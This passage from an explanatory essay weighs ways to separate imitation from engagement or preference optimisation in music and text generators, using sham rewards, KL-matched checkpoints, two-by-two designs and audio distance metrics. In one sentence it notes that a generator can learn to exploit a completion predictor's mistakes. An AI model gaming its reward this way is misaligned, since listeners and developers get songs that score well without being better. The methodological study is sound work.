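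Part of the improvement may come from fixing the base model's faults. The base model sometimes wrote pieces with very few notes or long gaps, and a few that were completely silent. Jonason and colleagues removed the ratings affected by silence before the analysis. The tuned model wrote more notes, left fewer pauses and varied the loudness more. Listeners might well enjoy those changes, but that doesn't mean they would choose the tuned model's pieces over competent piano music.

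The predicted scores are less believable than the ratings. They were often higher than the scores the same program gave to recordings by professional pianists, including Vladimir Ashkenazy playing a Chopin waltz. Jonason and colleagues sensibly take this as evidence of the predictor's limits.

More aggressive tuning, with 1,000 steps and no KL penalty, raised predicted enjoyment further but made the pieces much more alike. Averaged over 1,000 pieces, the notes formed clear patterns, while the base model's notes were spread out. The 14 listeners heard only pieces from the mildly tuned model, so we don't know whether people would have liked the more aggressively tuned model's pieces when heard one at a time.

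### Real and damaged tunes in ABC notation

Preference tuning can also use real music directly, which makes it harder to distinguish from imitation. In *How Far Can Pretrained LLMs Go in Symbolic Music?*, Kumar, Karystinaios and colleagues (2026) adapted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to write tunes in ABC notation. They made one version by supervised fine-tuning and another by direct preference optimisation, then compared both with the original.

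In each pair of tunes in the preference data, the preferred one was the existing target, and the rejected one was a copy in which a program had changed the key, swapped notes at random and deleted lines. No listener chose between them. The model was therefore learning to favour intact human music over damaged copies. Although the algorithm was preference tuning, the information it received was much closer to what imitation training provides.

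On short tunes in one of the test collections, supervised fine-tuning reduced perplexity from 28 to 9, while direct preference optimisation increased it to 517. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token in held-out music, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens. Direct preference optimisation can increase perplexity because it rewards the model for making the real tune more probable relative to the damaged one, which can happen even when both become less probable.

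A second measure, which compares the generated tunes as a whole with real ones, did not give a consistent ranking across collections. Both methods also damaged the model's general knowledge. Its score on a multiple-choice test, where guessing would give about 25%, fell from 59% to 29% after supervised fine-tuning and to 31% after preference tuning. Kumar and colleagues used no human raters and did not measure variety among the tunes, so their study provides evidence about drift but not about appeal.

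### Assigning a change to a training stage

When preference tuning follows supervised fine-tuning, the experimenter needs to separate the effects of the two stages. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) show how to do this with checkpoints in *Value Drifts*. They studied the opinions language models express, but the same method would work for studying the length of a song's introduction.

They asked each checkpoint 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and collected five answers to each. Another language model estimated the probability that each answer was supportive, neutral or opposed. They calculated how much these probabilities changed during each training stage, and at what point in the stage the change was essentially complete.

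Most of the change came from supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. That probability had nearly peaked after 9% of the training. Fine-tuning the same model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but raised that of a supportive one by 0.15. These shifts resemble the training data, in which about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

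Preference tuning on two standard datasets usually changed the answers less. Bhatia and colleagues call the effect minimal, which seems to understate it a little, since support on climate change rose by 0.27 with one of the three algorithms they tried.

The small changes may have been due to the data. In the standard datasets, the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same opinion and differed in style. A further experiment therefore used pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Direct preference optimisation raised support on immigration by 0.53 when the supportive answers were preferred. Reversing the labels moved the model only partway towards opposition. An older algorithm with a strong KL penalty produced almost no change in either direction, although a smaller penalty allowed more.

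In music generation, a feature can stay the same during preference tuning even if listeners care about it. If both clips in every pair have ten-second introductions, listeners' choices can't show whether they prefer shorter ones. A feature may also stay the same because the KL penalty was too large to let the tuned model move far from the base generator.

The gain credited to a training stage can also depend on which stages came before it. Suppose, using invented figures, that songs from a raw model have a completion rate of 50%, fine-tuning raises it to 62%, and preference tuning then raises it to 66%. Preference tuning appears to contribute 4 points. But if preference tuning alone would have raised the raw model's rate to 63%, its contribution would appear to be 13 points. Checkpoints show when the rate changed, but not how much each stage would have contributed in a different order.

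### A sham reward

The experimenter tunes another copy of the base model on a sham reward, made by shuffling the listeners' labels, to test whether almost any tuning would have helped.

The simplest control is to label a random clip in each pair as the preferred one, then train a new reward model on those labels. This control may be too weak, because a reward model trained on random labels might give almost the same score to every clip, and the generator would barely change. A better control is to keep the original reward model but shuffle its scores among the clips for each prompt. The generator then receives the same range of scores as before, but they no longer depend on how the clips sound.

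As with the maths rewards mentioned earlier, tuning on random preferences can improve a model's accuracy. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, tuned a small language model on pairs of its own correct answers to maths problems. In one version, a score based on the model's uncertainty determined the preferred answer, while in the control it was chosen at random. Average accuracy on four tests rose from 25.9% to 29.0% with the uncertainty score and to 27.8% with random preferences, so the control achieved 60% of the gain. The difference between the two versions was 1.25 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.90 to 3.47, so the uncertainty score may have helped, but this experiment can't establish that it did.

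The control in that experiment still contained some useful information, because all its answers were correct. For their separate reinforcement learning experiments, Gwak and Ritter suggest shuffling the extra rewards among the same answers. I would use the same method for songs.

The effect of a sham reward depends on the model being trained, so researchers cannot measure it once and subtract it everywhere. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards. One checkpoint gained more on average, and its results also varied more. A song generator trained with sham rewards therefore has to start from the same base model as the one trained with real rewards, and a single run is not enough.

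It also helps to reverse the labels, as Bhatia and colleagues did, so that the generator is trained to favour the clips listeners rejected. This should make its music worse if tuning works by learning what listeners like, but might also improve it if tuning mostly works by sharpening the model.

Neither MusicRL nor SMART included a sham reward. Outsiders can't add one to MusicRL because, as Herremans and Roy point out, Google has kept the preference data private. They could add one using TuneJury, which was trained on four open collections of human judgements.

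### Equal steps and equal distance

The real and sham versions should train for the same number of steps, since a model has more opportunity to change in any way when it trains for longer. The three versions in MusicRL trained for different numbers of steps, which is reasonable when the aim is to find the best model but makes it harder to attribute the differences between them to the rewards.

Equal steps do not guarantee equal movement, because a consistent reward will usually push a generator further than a random one. The experimenter can therefore also compare checkpoints at the same KL divergence from the base model. To estimate this, generate many songs x₁, …, xₙ from the tuned model q and calculate

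(1/n) Σ [log q(xᵢ) − log p₀(xᵢ)],

where p₀ is the base model. This is the average amount by which the tuned model gives its own songs a higher log-probability than the base model does.

In the earlier example with three types of song, real tuning raised the mean reward from 0.70 to 1.35 at a KL divergence of 0.32. At the same divergence, a generator tuned on a sham reward that happens to favour rock would make about 22% ballads, 69% rock songs and 9% dance tracks, with a mean reward of 0.87. Both generators have moved equally far from the base model, so the difference between 1.35 and 0.87 is due to the direction in which they moved. The sham version still beats the base model by luck, which is another reason to run several sham versions.

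Cideron and colleagues plotted their automatic scores against KL divergence, so they had most of what they needed for such a comparison. However, their listeners heard checkpoints chosen for quality, not matched for divergence. They also plotted MusicRL-RU's divergence from MusicRL-R instead of from MusicLM, and adding that to MusicRL-R's divergence from MusicLM does not give MusicRL-RU's divergence from MusicLM.

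### A reward for audio quality alone

Listeners may prefer tuned songs mainly because they sound cleaner. To check, the experimenter can tune a separate copy of the base generator on an audio-quality score and ask listeners to compare its clips with those from the preference-tuned version. If listeners like both equally, cleaner sound may be enough to explain why they prefer tuned songs.

Cideron and colleagues trained this version, but did not include it in the listening test. Its predicted audio quality rose from 3.5 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.0 for the version tuned on user choices. MusicRL-R is the nearest substitute, but its reward also included text match. Its results suggest that much of the improvement over MusicLM did not require data on users' choices, while the further gain of MusicRL-RU suggests that this data also helped.

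Developers of more recent systems could easily make this comparison. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate reward models for musicality, accurate lyrics and agreement with the prompt. A developer with all three could tune a separate copy of the generator on each and ask listeners to compare the results.

### When the base model has already had help

All these controls start from the base model, so they can't show what made it appealing in the first place. In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, for example, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) preference-tuned a model that they had already put through supervised fine-tuning on a selected corpus. They had ranked songs within each genre by predicted musicality and favoured the high-scoring ones.

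They then applied direct preference optimisation to about 2,000 pairs ranked by music experts. On a scale of 1 to 10, predicted musicality rose from 5.64 to 5.75 and predicted enjoyment from 7.63 to 7.71. These gains are small, but preferences may have contributed more to the finished generator than they show, because selecting the fine-tuning data may already have produced much of the available improvement. The musicality predictor was also used to select that data, so the scores are not an independent check, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Voters on a public website compared the finished model with its competitors, but their votes don't measure the effect of preference tuning.

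Kumar and colleagues used a base model that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Even a raw model may have learned from a corpus selected for engagement. If both versions of a generator have a completion rate of 70%, preference tuning did not raise completion, but earlier optimisation may have. To find out, we would need to test the model from before that earlier stage, or train a new one on different data.

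## Varying the training data and the training objective separately

To find out how much of a song generator's appeal comes from popular training data and how much from a reward, an experimenter can train four generators. Two learn from a random sample of a catalogue. The other two learn from an engagement-selected corpus, made up of the songs in the same catalogue that listeners finished most often. In each pair, one generator gets only likelihood training, and the other gets likelihood training followed by training on an engagement reward.

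The reward model should learn from the same completion records that the experimenter used to choose the popular songs, and both reward-trained generators should use it. If the experimenter chose the songs by completions but trained the reward model on "likes", a difference in the results could come from the choice of signal rather than from how the training used it. The four generators also need the same architecture, prompts, decoding settings and listeners.

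Suppose that listeners finish the generators' songs at these (invented) rates:

| | Likelihood training alone | Likelihood training, then engagement reward |
|---|---|---|
| Random corpus | 50% | 58% |
| Engagement-selected corpus | 56% | 60% |

Training four music generators from scratch takes a lot of compute. Fine-tuning copies of one base model on the two corpora takes less, but if the base model has already learned from popular music, all four generators will inherit that influence, and the experiment will probably underestimate the effect of the data.

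### Reading the four completion rates

Training on the popular corpus instead of the random one raises completion by 6 points without a reward, from 50% to 56%, but by only 2 points with a reward, so the average effect of the data is 4 points. The reward adds 8 points after training on the random corpus and 4 points after training on the popular one, so the average effect of the objective is 6 points.

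The interaction is the amount by which the reward's effect changes with the corpus:

(60 − 56) − (58 − 50) = −4 points.

If the two effects added up, the fourth generator would have reached 64%. It reached 60%, probably because the effects of the data and the reward partly overlap. A generator that has already learned early choruses from popular songs will change less when a reward favours them.

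The earlier example with ballads, rock songs and dance tracks shows the same pattern. Selecting the corpus and training on the reward each raised the mean reward from 0.70 to 1.35 alone. Doing both would raise it to 1.76, less than the 2.00 it would reach if the two gains were added together. No song earns more than 2, so the gains must shrink as the generator improves.

A negative interaction could also arise if interruptions keep listeners from finishing more than about 60% of songs, however good the songs are. The experimenter can check by including some of the best human-made songs in the same test. If listeners finish 75% of those, the completion rate had room to rise. Alternatively, the reward model may distinguish bad songs from good ones but not good ones from very good ones, which would make it less useful to a generator that already makes good songs.

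When the training data and the reward interact, the share of the improvement attributed to each depends on the order in which they are added, as it does with successive training stages. The best and worst generators differ by 10 points. The reward accounts for 4 of those points if the popular data is added first, and 8 if the reward is added first.

Interactions are also hard to measure. With n independent plays per generator, the standard error of the interaction is about 1/√n, twice that of either average effect. A thousand plays per generator gives a standard error of about 3 points, which is too large to distinguish an interaction of −4 points from zero. Ten thousand plays per generator reduces it to 1 point. These figures understate the uncertainty, because plays by the same listener are not independent and two training runs with the same recipe can produce rather different generators.

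### Matching the two corpora

The songs that listeners finish most often differ from a random sample of the catalogue in more than their ability to hold listeners. They may include more dance music, and a generator trained on them would then make more dance music too. The experimenter can remove this difference by drawing the random songs in the same genre proportions as the most-finished ones. But if part of the appeal of the most-finished songs comes from their genre, matching removes that part from the estimate. Training another generator on an unmatched random corpus would show how large that part is.

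Release dates matter because older items have had longer to collect a response. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ViCo*, collected 3 million comments from TikTok videos and found that later comments received fewer likes on average. A reward model trained on the raw like counts agreed with human annotators about which of two comments was more engaging only 54.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the team kept only pairs in which the better-liked comment was also the later one, so that extra time could not explain its likes, agreement rose to 80.4%. Completion rates are less affected by this problem than play counts, but tastes and recording styles also change over time, so the two music corpora should still cover the same years.

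The experiment should also control for fame, since fans may finish almost any song by a favourite singer. Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*, studied images in companies' tweets and ranked each account's tweets separately, which kept the biggest brands from filling the "most liked" group. Their predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with account-adjusted likes. Without the company's name and the date, the correlation fell to 0.45. In music, the experimenter could compare more and less popular songs by the same artists.

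The corpora should also match in audio quality, or the generator trained on the popular corpus may simply produce cleaner sound. Most of the matching can rely on production-quality scores from a program such as Meta Audiobox Aesthetics, as long as people also listen to a sample from each corpus.

A study of text suggests that song length is another variable worth matching. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing AI Manipulation Risks in Brazilian YouTube Climate Discourse*, tested whether classifiers could tell which of two comments on the same video had more likes. BERTimbau, a Portuguese language model, was right 84% of the time, but only 49% of the time when the two comments had almost the same number of words. Repeating the test on five different splits of the data gave a smaller fall, from 82% to 71% (give or take 14 points). Length probably accounted for some, but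 not all, of the classifier's success.

Finally, the corpora need to be the same size, preferably measured in hours of audio rather than number of songs. The experimenter should remove duplicates first, because hits come with remixes, live versions and covers. A popular corpus with ten versions of each hit contains much less variety than a corpus of the same size without duplicates.

### Popular examples without a reward

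Dong and colleagues also ran an experiment that corresponds to the left-hand column of the table. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama, an open language model, on comments from the most-liked 10% and another on randomly chosen comments. Both copies were trained on 4,000 comments for the same number of passes, and neither received a reward. Each then wrote 1,100 comments in response to the titles and descriptions of 100 new videos.

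The published estimates are 7.25 likes per comment for the copy trained on popular comments and 2.20 for the other. The team did not post the generated comments, so a program estimated each one's likes by finding the real comment with the most similar embedding and using that comment's like count. This method does not account for who posts the comment, when, or under which video.

The team repeated the calculation using the average of the two, three, four and five nearest comments. The popular copy's estimate was higher in all five versions, ranging from 4.88 to 7.96, compared with 2.07 to 2.58 for the random copy. But the threefold advantage is less certain than it looks. We can work out from the published averages that the popular copy's second-nearest comments averaged about 2.5 likes, while its fourth-nearest averaged about 17. A few extremely popular comments probably caused the jump.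 The popular copy's comments were also less similar to their nearest real neighbours (0.79, compared with 0.89 for the random copy), so the prediction for them is less reliable.

If the estimates are even roughly right, imitation alone can produce engaging output. Likes affected only the choice of training examples. The loss function did not include them, and no program scored the models' comments during training.

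The popular copy may have learned mainly to write longer comments, since Dong and colleagues don't describe matching the two training sets for length. The experiment also had no reward-trained copies, so it can't show what a reward would have added.

### Experiments that add a reward

Fine-tuning on popular examples doesn't always raise predicted engagement. In *Behavior Optimized Image Generation*, Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, on images from companies' most-liked tweets. They trained another copy using a reward from a model trained on the same kind of tweets. For prompts based on well-liked tweets, mean predicted engagement was 242.5 for the original generator, 239.0 for the copy fine-tuned on popular images and 254.9 for the copy trained with the reward.

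Imitation training reduced a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 35.0 to 26.0, while reward training raised it slightly, to 36.5. The imitator produced the images closest to the real ones and had the lowest predicted engagement.

The same model supplied both the reward and the final scores, which gave the reward-trained copy an unfair advantage. The experiment also lacked a copy fine-tuned on randomly chosen tweets, so we can't tell whether popular images were bad examples or whether fine-tuning on any of these images would have lowered the score. Khurana and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with a new predictor and differently selected data, and reported that imitation and reward training each raised predicted engagement. The earlier fall may therefore be due more to that set-up than to imitation.

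Sun and colleagues' study is closer to the top row of the table. They trained a comment generator by imitation, favouring unusual comments over ones like "so cute", and then trained it further on a reward based on likes. The average score from their reward model rose from 0.16 to 0.44. That score is circular in the same way, but human annotators preferred the reward-trained version in 81.7% of comparisons. The study did not include a generator trained only on the most-liked comments, which might have done just as well.

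This result cannot be combined with the Brazilian one to complete the table. Calculating the interaction requires all four completion rates to be on the same scale, and the two results come from different platforms and languages and are based on different measures of appeal.

### Filtering a generator's own songs

The two-by-two experiment changes the source of the examples as well as the objective. Its likelihood-only generators learn from existing songs, but reward training uses songs that the generator makes itself. Adding an intermediate generator, trained by the rejection sampling that Meta used for its chat characters, helps separate the two changes. The base model makes, say, 64 songs for each prompt, and the experimenter fine-tunes it on the few that the reward model scores highest.

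The intermediate generator uses the same signal as the reward-trained one and also learns from generated songs, but its training objective is ordinary imitation. If listeners finish its songs as often as those of the reward-trained generator, the benefit came from the signal, and a developer could have used that signal without reward training.

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives a formula that covers this case. Filtered fine-tuning maximises

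Σ μ(x) R(x) log π(x),

where μ is the distribution that the examples came from, R(x) is the reward, π is the model in training, and the sum includes only outputs with positive rewards. If every example has a reward of 1 and the examples came from somewhere else, this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If the examples came from the model itself, the formula describes learning from its own successes.

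If songs that pass the filter get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, the first small step of fine-tuning on the model's own filtered songs points, on average, in the same direction as reward training without a KL penalty. Both methods raise the log-probability of each passing song in proportion to how often the model makes it. The methods then diverge, because reward training keeps generating new songs from the changed model while filtered fine-tuning keeps imitating the old ones. Generating and filtering new songs more often brings the methods closer together. With ideal training, as we saw earlier, weighting the data and adding a reward can give exactly the same generator.

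### Imitation or optimisation?

Filtered fine-tuning falls between the usual definitions, such as those in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because it trains the model to imitate examples but draws them from the model's own outputs.

As with Meta's procedure, whether training on selected songs counts as engagement optimisation depends on who selected them and on what signal. It is engagement optimisation if the songs were chosen because people are most likely to finish them, but closer to preference tuning if music experts chose them for their melodies. Filtering out only silent or distorted files is neither, although it might well raise completion rates.

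Training on existing songs is harder to classify. Listeners and radio stations may have decided years ago which songs a public archive would keep, but they weren't trying to improve a generator, so it would be misleading to call training on the archive engagement optimisation. But a developer who sorts the same archive by completion rate and keeps the top tenth, to make songs that people finish, is optimising for engagement.

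The two-by-two experiment would attribute the effect to the data in both cases, because it measures how the choice of songs affected completion, not why someone chose them.

### The same signal used in two ways

The most direct comparison of filtering with reward training is *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026). Chaudhry trained a small language model on arithmetic problems, such as counting the numbers in a range that pass several tests. Each problem has one correct whole-number answer, which a program can check. For filtered imitation, the base model answered each problem 192 times, and Chaudhry fine-tuned it on the correct answers. For reward training, the model answered each problem eight times whenever it came up and learned from how each answer compared with the other seven.

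The experiment applied each of these two methods to three sets of training problems, with three training runs per combination. The easy and mixed sets had 100 problems each. The curated set contained the 73 mixed problems that the base model solved in one to seven of eight attempts. On 300 new problems, the base model scored 67.3%.

| Training problems | Filtered imitation | Reward training | Difference (points) |
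|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

The first two rows form a complete two-by-two experiment, with difficulty in place of popularity. The interaction is about +0.8 points, so moving to mixed problems helped both methods by a similar amount. But we shouldn't read much into so small a figure, because accuracy in the three reward-training runs on easy problems ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%, a spread nearly as large as the 8-point reward effect in the song example.

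Reward training clearly beat filtered imitation, though Chaudhry took care not to put it at a disadvantage. Chaudhry tuned filtered imitation over 27 runs but used a single recipe from earlier work for reward training. On the easy and mixed sets, each method also had 19,200 generated answers.

The filter kept every distinct correct answer, and the base model mostly gets easy problems right, so only 595 of the 7,961 answers kept from the mixed set came from hard problems. But hard test problems accounted for 85% of reward training's gain over the base model on that set. Keeping the same number of answers for each problem might have narrowed the gap.

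Training on fresh answers helped a little. When Chaudhry repeated the cycle of answering, filtering and fine-tuning three times on the curated set, accuracy rose to 70.1%, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The size of this gain is uncertain, because retesting the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. Reward training, by comparison, drew new answers 300 times. Chaudhry cites two 2025 studies in which filtering new answers at every iteration came close to reward training.

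The benefit of reward training probably depended on what was rewarded. In two controls, each run once, accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards and to 63.7% when the reward depended only on stating a final answer within the length limit.

These results may not carry over to songs. A program can check a sum perfectly, but a generator can learn to exploit a completion predictor's mistakes, so listeners have to judge the songs. A fair test would also give both methods the same number of generated songs, refresh those songs equally often, and have the filter keep the same number for each prompt.

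No published experiment seems to do this for music, and none seems to fill all four cells of the two-by-two table. The nearest is a pilot by Singh, Aryasomayajula and colleagues (2025), *Improving AI-generated music with user-guided training*. Five people rated songs from an open generator, and the team fine-tuned it on the 100 best-rated songs. A group of 50 then used both versions, and the team trained a third on 100 of the second version's better-rated songs. The fine-tuning also gave more weight to songs with higher ratings and longer listening times, so it used listeners' behaviour as well as their opinions.

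On a scale of 1 to 5, average ratings rose from 2.75 to 2.95 and then to 3.34. People had used ten existing songs as starting points, and not equally often with each version. Giving the ten equal weight produces almost the same averages (2.73, 2.96 and 3.29), so the mix of starting points does not explain the improvement, but further training of any kind might. Singh and colleagues did not test this by fine-tuning a version on 100 randomly chosen songs from the same generator, which would have taken little extra work. They also had no reward-trained version, so the pilot can't show whether a reward based on the same ratings and listening times would have worked better.

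## Measuring distance from held-out data

An experimenter who cannot retrain a generator can measure how far its songs are from held-out data. If the generator imitates faithfully, its songs should differ from held-out recordings about as much as two random samples of those recordings differ from each other. Training on an engagement reward should increase the distance, because it makes some kinds of song more common than they are in the data. But the distance will also be large if the generator imitates poorly, or if it accurately imitates popular songs and the held-out collection includes songs of every level of popularity.

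### Fréchet Audio Distance

*Fréchet Audio Distance* (Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues, 2018) introduced the most common measure, usually called FAD, to judge programs that clean up noisy recordings. FAD starts with a trained encoder, which turns audio into embeddings. Kilgour and colleagues used VGGish, a network trained to label the sound of YouTube videos, which turns one second of audio into 128 numbers. They applied it to one-second windows, starting every half second, in each clip and in a large reference set of real music.

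For each set, a program then calculates the mean of the embeddings and their covariance matrix, which records how much each of the 128 numbers varies and how they vary together. FAD treats each set as a bell curve in 128 dimensions with that mean and covariance, and the distance between the two curves is

FAD = ‖μr − μg‖² + tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½),

where μr and Σr are the mean and covariance of the reference set, μg and Σg are those of the generated set, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is the squared distance between the two average embeddings. The second compares how the embeddings spread out, and is zero when the covariances match.

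*Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (2024) and *SsgCaps* (2026) both print the first term without its square. With this misprint, a gap of 0.1 between the means adds 0.1 to the result instead of 0.01.

### An example with two reference sets

If the encoder produces only one number per song, the formula becomes (μr − μg)² + (σr − σg)², where σ is the standard deviation. Suppose the held-out songs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the most popular songs among them have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.7. The base model's songs have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.95. After tuning, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.6.

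| Generator | Distance from held-out data | Distance from the popular subset |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.0125 | 0.3125 |
| Tuned model | 0.41 | 0.02 |

The base model looks like a much better imitator than the tuned model when both are compared with all the held-out data, but the tuned model looks better when they are compared with only the popular subset. The right reference set is a held-out part of whatever the generator last learned to imitate. If the developers fine-tuned it on popular songs, we would expect imitation to produce a distance of 0.02 from other popular songs, but if they used no such subset, imitation can't easily explain why the generator moved so close to them.

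A single distance also doesn't show how much of the change is in the mean and how much is in the spread. Of the tuned model's 0.41, 0.25 comes from the shift in the mean and 0.16 from the narrower spread. A generator whose mean stayed at 0 while its standard deviation fell to 0.36 would also score 0.41, and low-temperature sampling alone might cause that narrowing. The two terms are therefore worth reporting separately.

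Tuned songs can still sound like real ones at a distance of 0.41. Tuning has made some kinds of song rare without adding many new ones. If both sets follow bell curves, fewer than 1% of tuned songs lie outside the middle 95% of held-out songs, but about 30% of held-out songs lie outside the middle 95% of tuned songs.

### Agreement with listeners

Kilgour and colleagues tested FAD on real music that they had damaged with noise, pops, filters, echoes and changes of speed. Raters heard two versions of the same five seconds and chose the one that sounded more like a studio recording. FAD's correlation with these judgements was 0.52, compared with 0.39 for the best of three older measures. This is useful evidence about damaged recordings, but it doesn't show whether FAD can detect a dull song with clean sound, which a modern generator can produce.

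In *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation*, Gui, Gamper and colleagues (2023) asked ten people to rate 300 excerpts from two real collections and three generators. They calculated an FAD for each excerpt by comparing its embeddings with those of a whole reference set. When the embeddings came from VGGish, these scores correlated poorly with ratings of both sound and musical quality. The correlation was stronger with CLAP, an encoder trained to match audio with text descriptions.

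Scoring single songs also helps to find outliers and check what an encoder responds to. When Gui and colleagues scored a standard collection with VGGish, four of the five most distant excerpts were bagpipe music. Bagpipes are unusually easy for this kind of classifier to recognise, so their embeddings probably lie far from everything else.

In the same listening test, a generator called Mubert received the highest median rating for sound quality, ahead of the real recordings. A generator's output can therefore be far from real music partly because it sounds cleaner.

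*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences* (Huang, Novack and colleagues, 2025) compared distance with preference more directly. Its dataset, MusicPrefs, contains human choices on 2,520 pairs of clips from seven open generators. Nine paid annotators compared clips made from the same prompt, without seeing the prompt, and said which had clearer sound and which was more musical. Huang and colleagues ranked the generators once by these choices and once by FAD with VGGish.

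The rank correlation between FAD and the annotators was 0.14. Of the 21 pairs formed by the seven generators, FAD put 12 in the same order as the annotators and 9 in the opposite order, which is hardly better than chance. It ranked the three versions of MusicGen, the annotators' favourites, fourth, fifth and sixth.

Huang and colleagues proposed MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD) instead. MAD takes embeddings from MERT, an encoder trained on music without human labels, and groups the clips from both sets into clusters. It then compares the share of each set that falls into each cluster, so it does not require the embeddings to follow a bell curve. Its rank correlation with MusicPrefs was 0.62, meaning that MAD and the annotators ordered 17 of the 21 pairs of systems the same way. The other four pairs all involved Stable Audio Open, which MAD ranked first and the annotators ranked fifth.

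The paper describes MAD's correlation as statistically significant, but with only seven generators the p-value was 0.07. The annotators' instructions may have raised the correlation. Annotators judged how "conventionally musical" each clip was, and the instructions described unmusical clips as having little resemblance to typical music. A measure of distance from typical music should agree with those judgements to some extent, whether or not anyone would choose to listen to the clips.

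Researchers have not settled on a replacement for FAD. Modrzejewski and colleagues reviewed the evidence in October 2026 and noted that researchers have validated MAD on only one collection of preferences and that no standard protocol has emerged. *AudioGAR* (2026), published the same month, still reports FAD computed with VGGish, along with a second distance computed with another encoder.

### Reference sets and popularity

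Huang and colleagues recommend FMA-Pop as the default reference set for MAD. Gui and colleagues built this set of 4,230 songs from the 30 most popular songs in each genre of the Free Music Archive, leaving out genres such as spoken word. FMA-Pop was therefore selected by engagement, and a generator's closeness to it partly measures whether its songs resemble frequently played music. If reward training teaches a generator the features of popular songs, its distance from FMA-Pop may fall while its distance from its own training data rises, as in the example. The effect is probably weaker than it would be with chart hits, because the most-played ambient song on a free archive may not have reached many people.

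Gui and colleagues had good reason to choose popular songs as their reference set. The usual choice at the time was MusicCaps, a collection of ten-second YouTube extracts with captions by experts. Gui and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the captions and found that 39% described poor sound. Such recordings are a bad reference for judging whether a generator makes good music. But if the generator was trained on them and imitated them faithfully, it would reproduce the poor sound equally often, and a cleaner reference set would count this against it.

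A mismatched reference set can reverse a ranking. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues took tunes stored as notes, altered the pitch and timing of more and more of the notes, and turned each version into sound. With VGGish as the encoder and FMA-Pop as the reference set, sets with more altered notes mostly scored as closer to real music (rank correlation −0.69). When the reference set was the unaltered versions of the same tunes, FAD ranked the sets almost perfectly with every encoder. Held-out data would not match a generator's songs that closely, but the result strongly supports drawing the reference set from the generator's own source.

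In *Frechet Music Distance*, Retkowski, Stępniak and Modrzejewski (2024) show a similar effect with a version of the distance for music stored as notes. They tested two small generators trained on the same collection of folk tunes. The distance from the whole collection was 18 for the first generator and 105 for the second, which produced music only in C major, although about a third of the tunes are in other modes. Measured against the C major tunes alone, the distances were 33 for the first and 83 for the second.

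Neither generator's training included a reward, so the score of 105 came from imperfect imitation. If we knew only that score, we might have blamed engagement optimisation for what was really a failure to learn the rarer modes. The base model's distance from the data is therefore essential for interpreting the tuned model's. (The tuned model's distance from its base model is a different quantity.)

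### What encoders leave out

FAD can measure only differences that the encoder preserves. Jeong (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance*, altered real recordings in controlled ways and measured the resulting FAD with six encoders. Raising the pitch by one semitone produced a normalised score of 0.36 with VGGish and 0.04 with Whisper, an encoder trained to transcribe speech. Whisper was the least sensitive to noise and other damage to the sound, but the most sensitive to changes in the order of events. Jeong used speech and everyday noises, so the ranking may not hold for music.

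The order of events in a song matters a great deal for engagement, but FAD barely captures it. VGGish processes one second at a time, and FAD pools all the seconds, so rearranging a song's sections leaves almost every embedding unchanged. Tuning could teach a generator to move the chorus from the second minute to the first, and the distance would barely change even if listeners became much less likely to skip. One remedy is to encode only the first 30 seconds of each song, where an early chorus would replace some of the introduction.

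The distance can also miss changes in loudness. When Retkowski and colleagues randomly changed how hard the notes in a piano collection were struck, their distance stayed at approximately zero. After Jonason and colleagues tuned a piano model for enjoyment, it varied its loudness more, so this distance would have missed one of the changes that listeners may have liked.

Different encoders can also give conflicting results for the same tuned generator, as they did with the tuning method DRAGON. Averaging their scores would not resolve the conflict, because their scales differ greatly. In Jeong's tests, one encoder's distances exceeded 148 while another's barely reached 1.

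### Why agreement with listeners can be a disadvantage

To tell imitation from engagement optimisation, we need to know whether appeal rises as songs move away from the data, so we need to measure distance and appeal independently. Developers, by contrast, usually want a metric that agrees with listeners, because it saves them from running a listening test.

If researchers try hundreds of combinations of encoder, reference set and formula, and keep the one whose distances fall most reliably as ratings rise, almost any tuning that makes songs more appealing will also reduce their measured distance from real music. The tuning will look like better imitation even if the songs have become less like the training data.

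This is less of a problem for MAD, because Huang and colleagues chose it for its ability to detect artificial changes and only afterwards compared it with people's choices. But the changes included noise and wrong notes, which most people dislike, so MAD may still be better at detecting unpleasant differences than pleasant ones.

A correlation between appeal and typicality may also be real rather than a fault in the measurement. *Do Music Generative Models Understand Musical Qualities?* (2026) reports that a music generator's internal signals track which of its outputs listeners rate highly. If those signals partly reflect how typical a clip is, even a perfect distance metric would correlate with appeal. We want to discover that correlation from the data, so we cannot use it to choose the metric.

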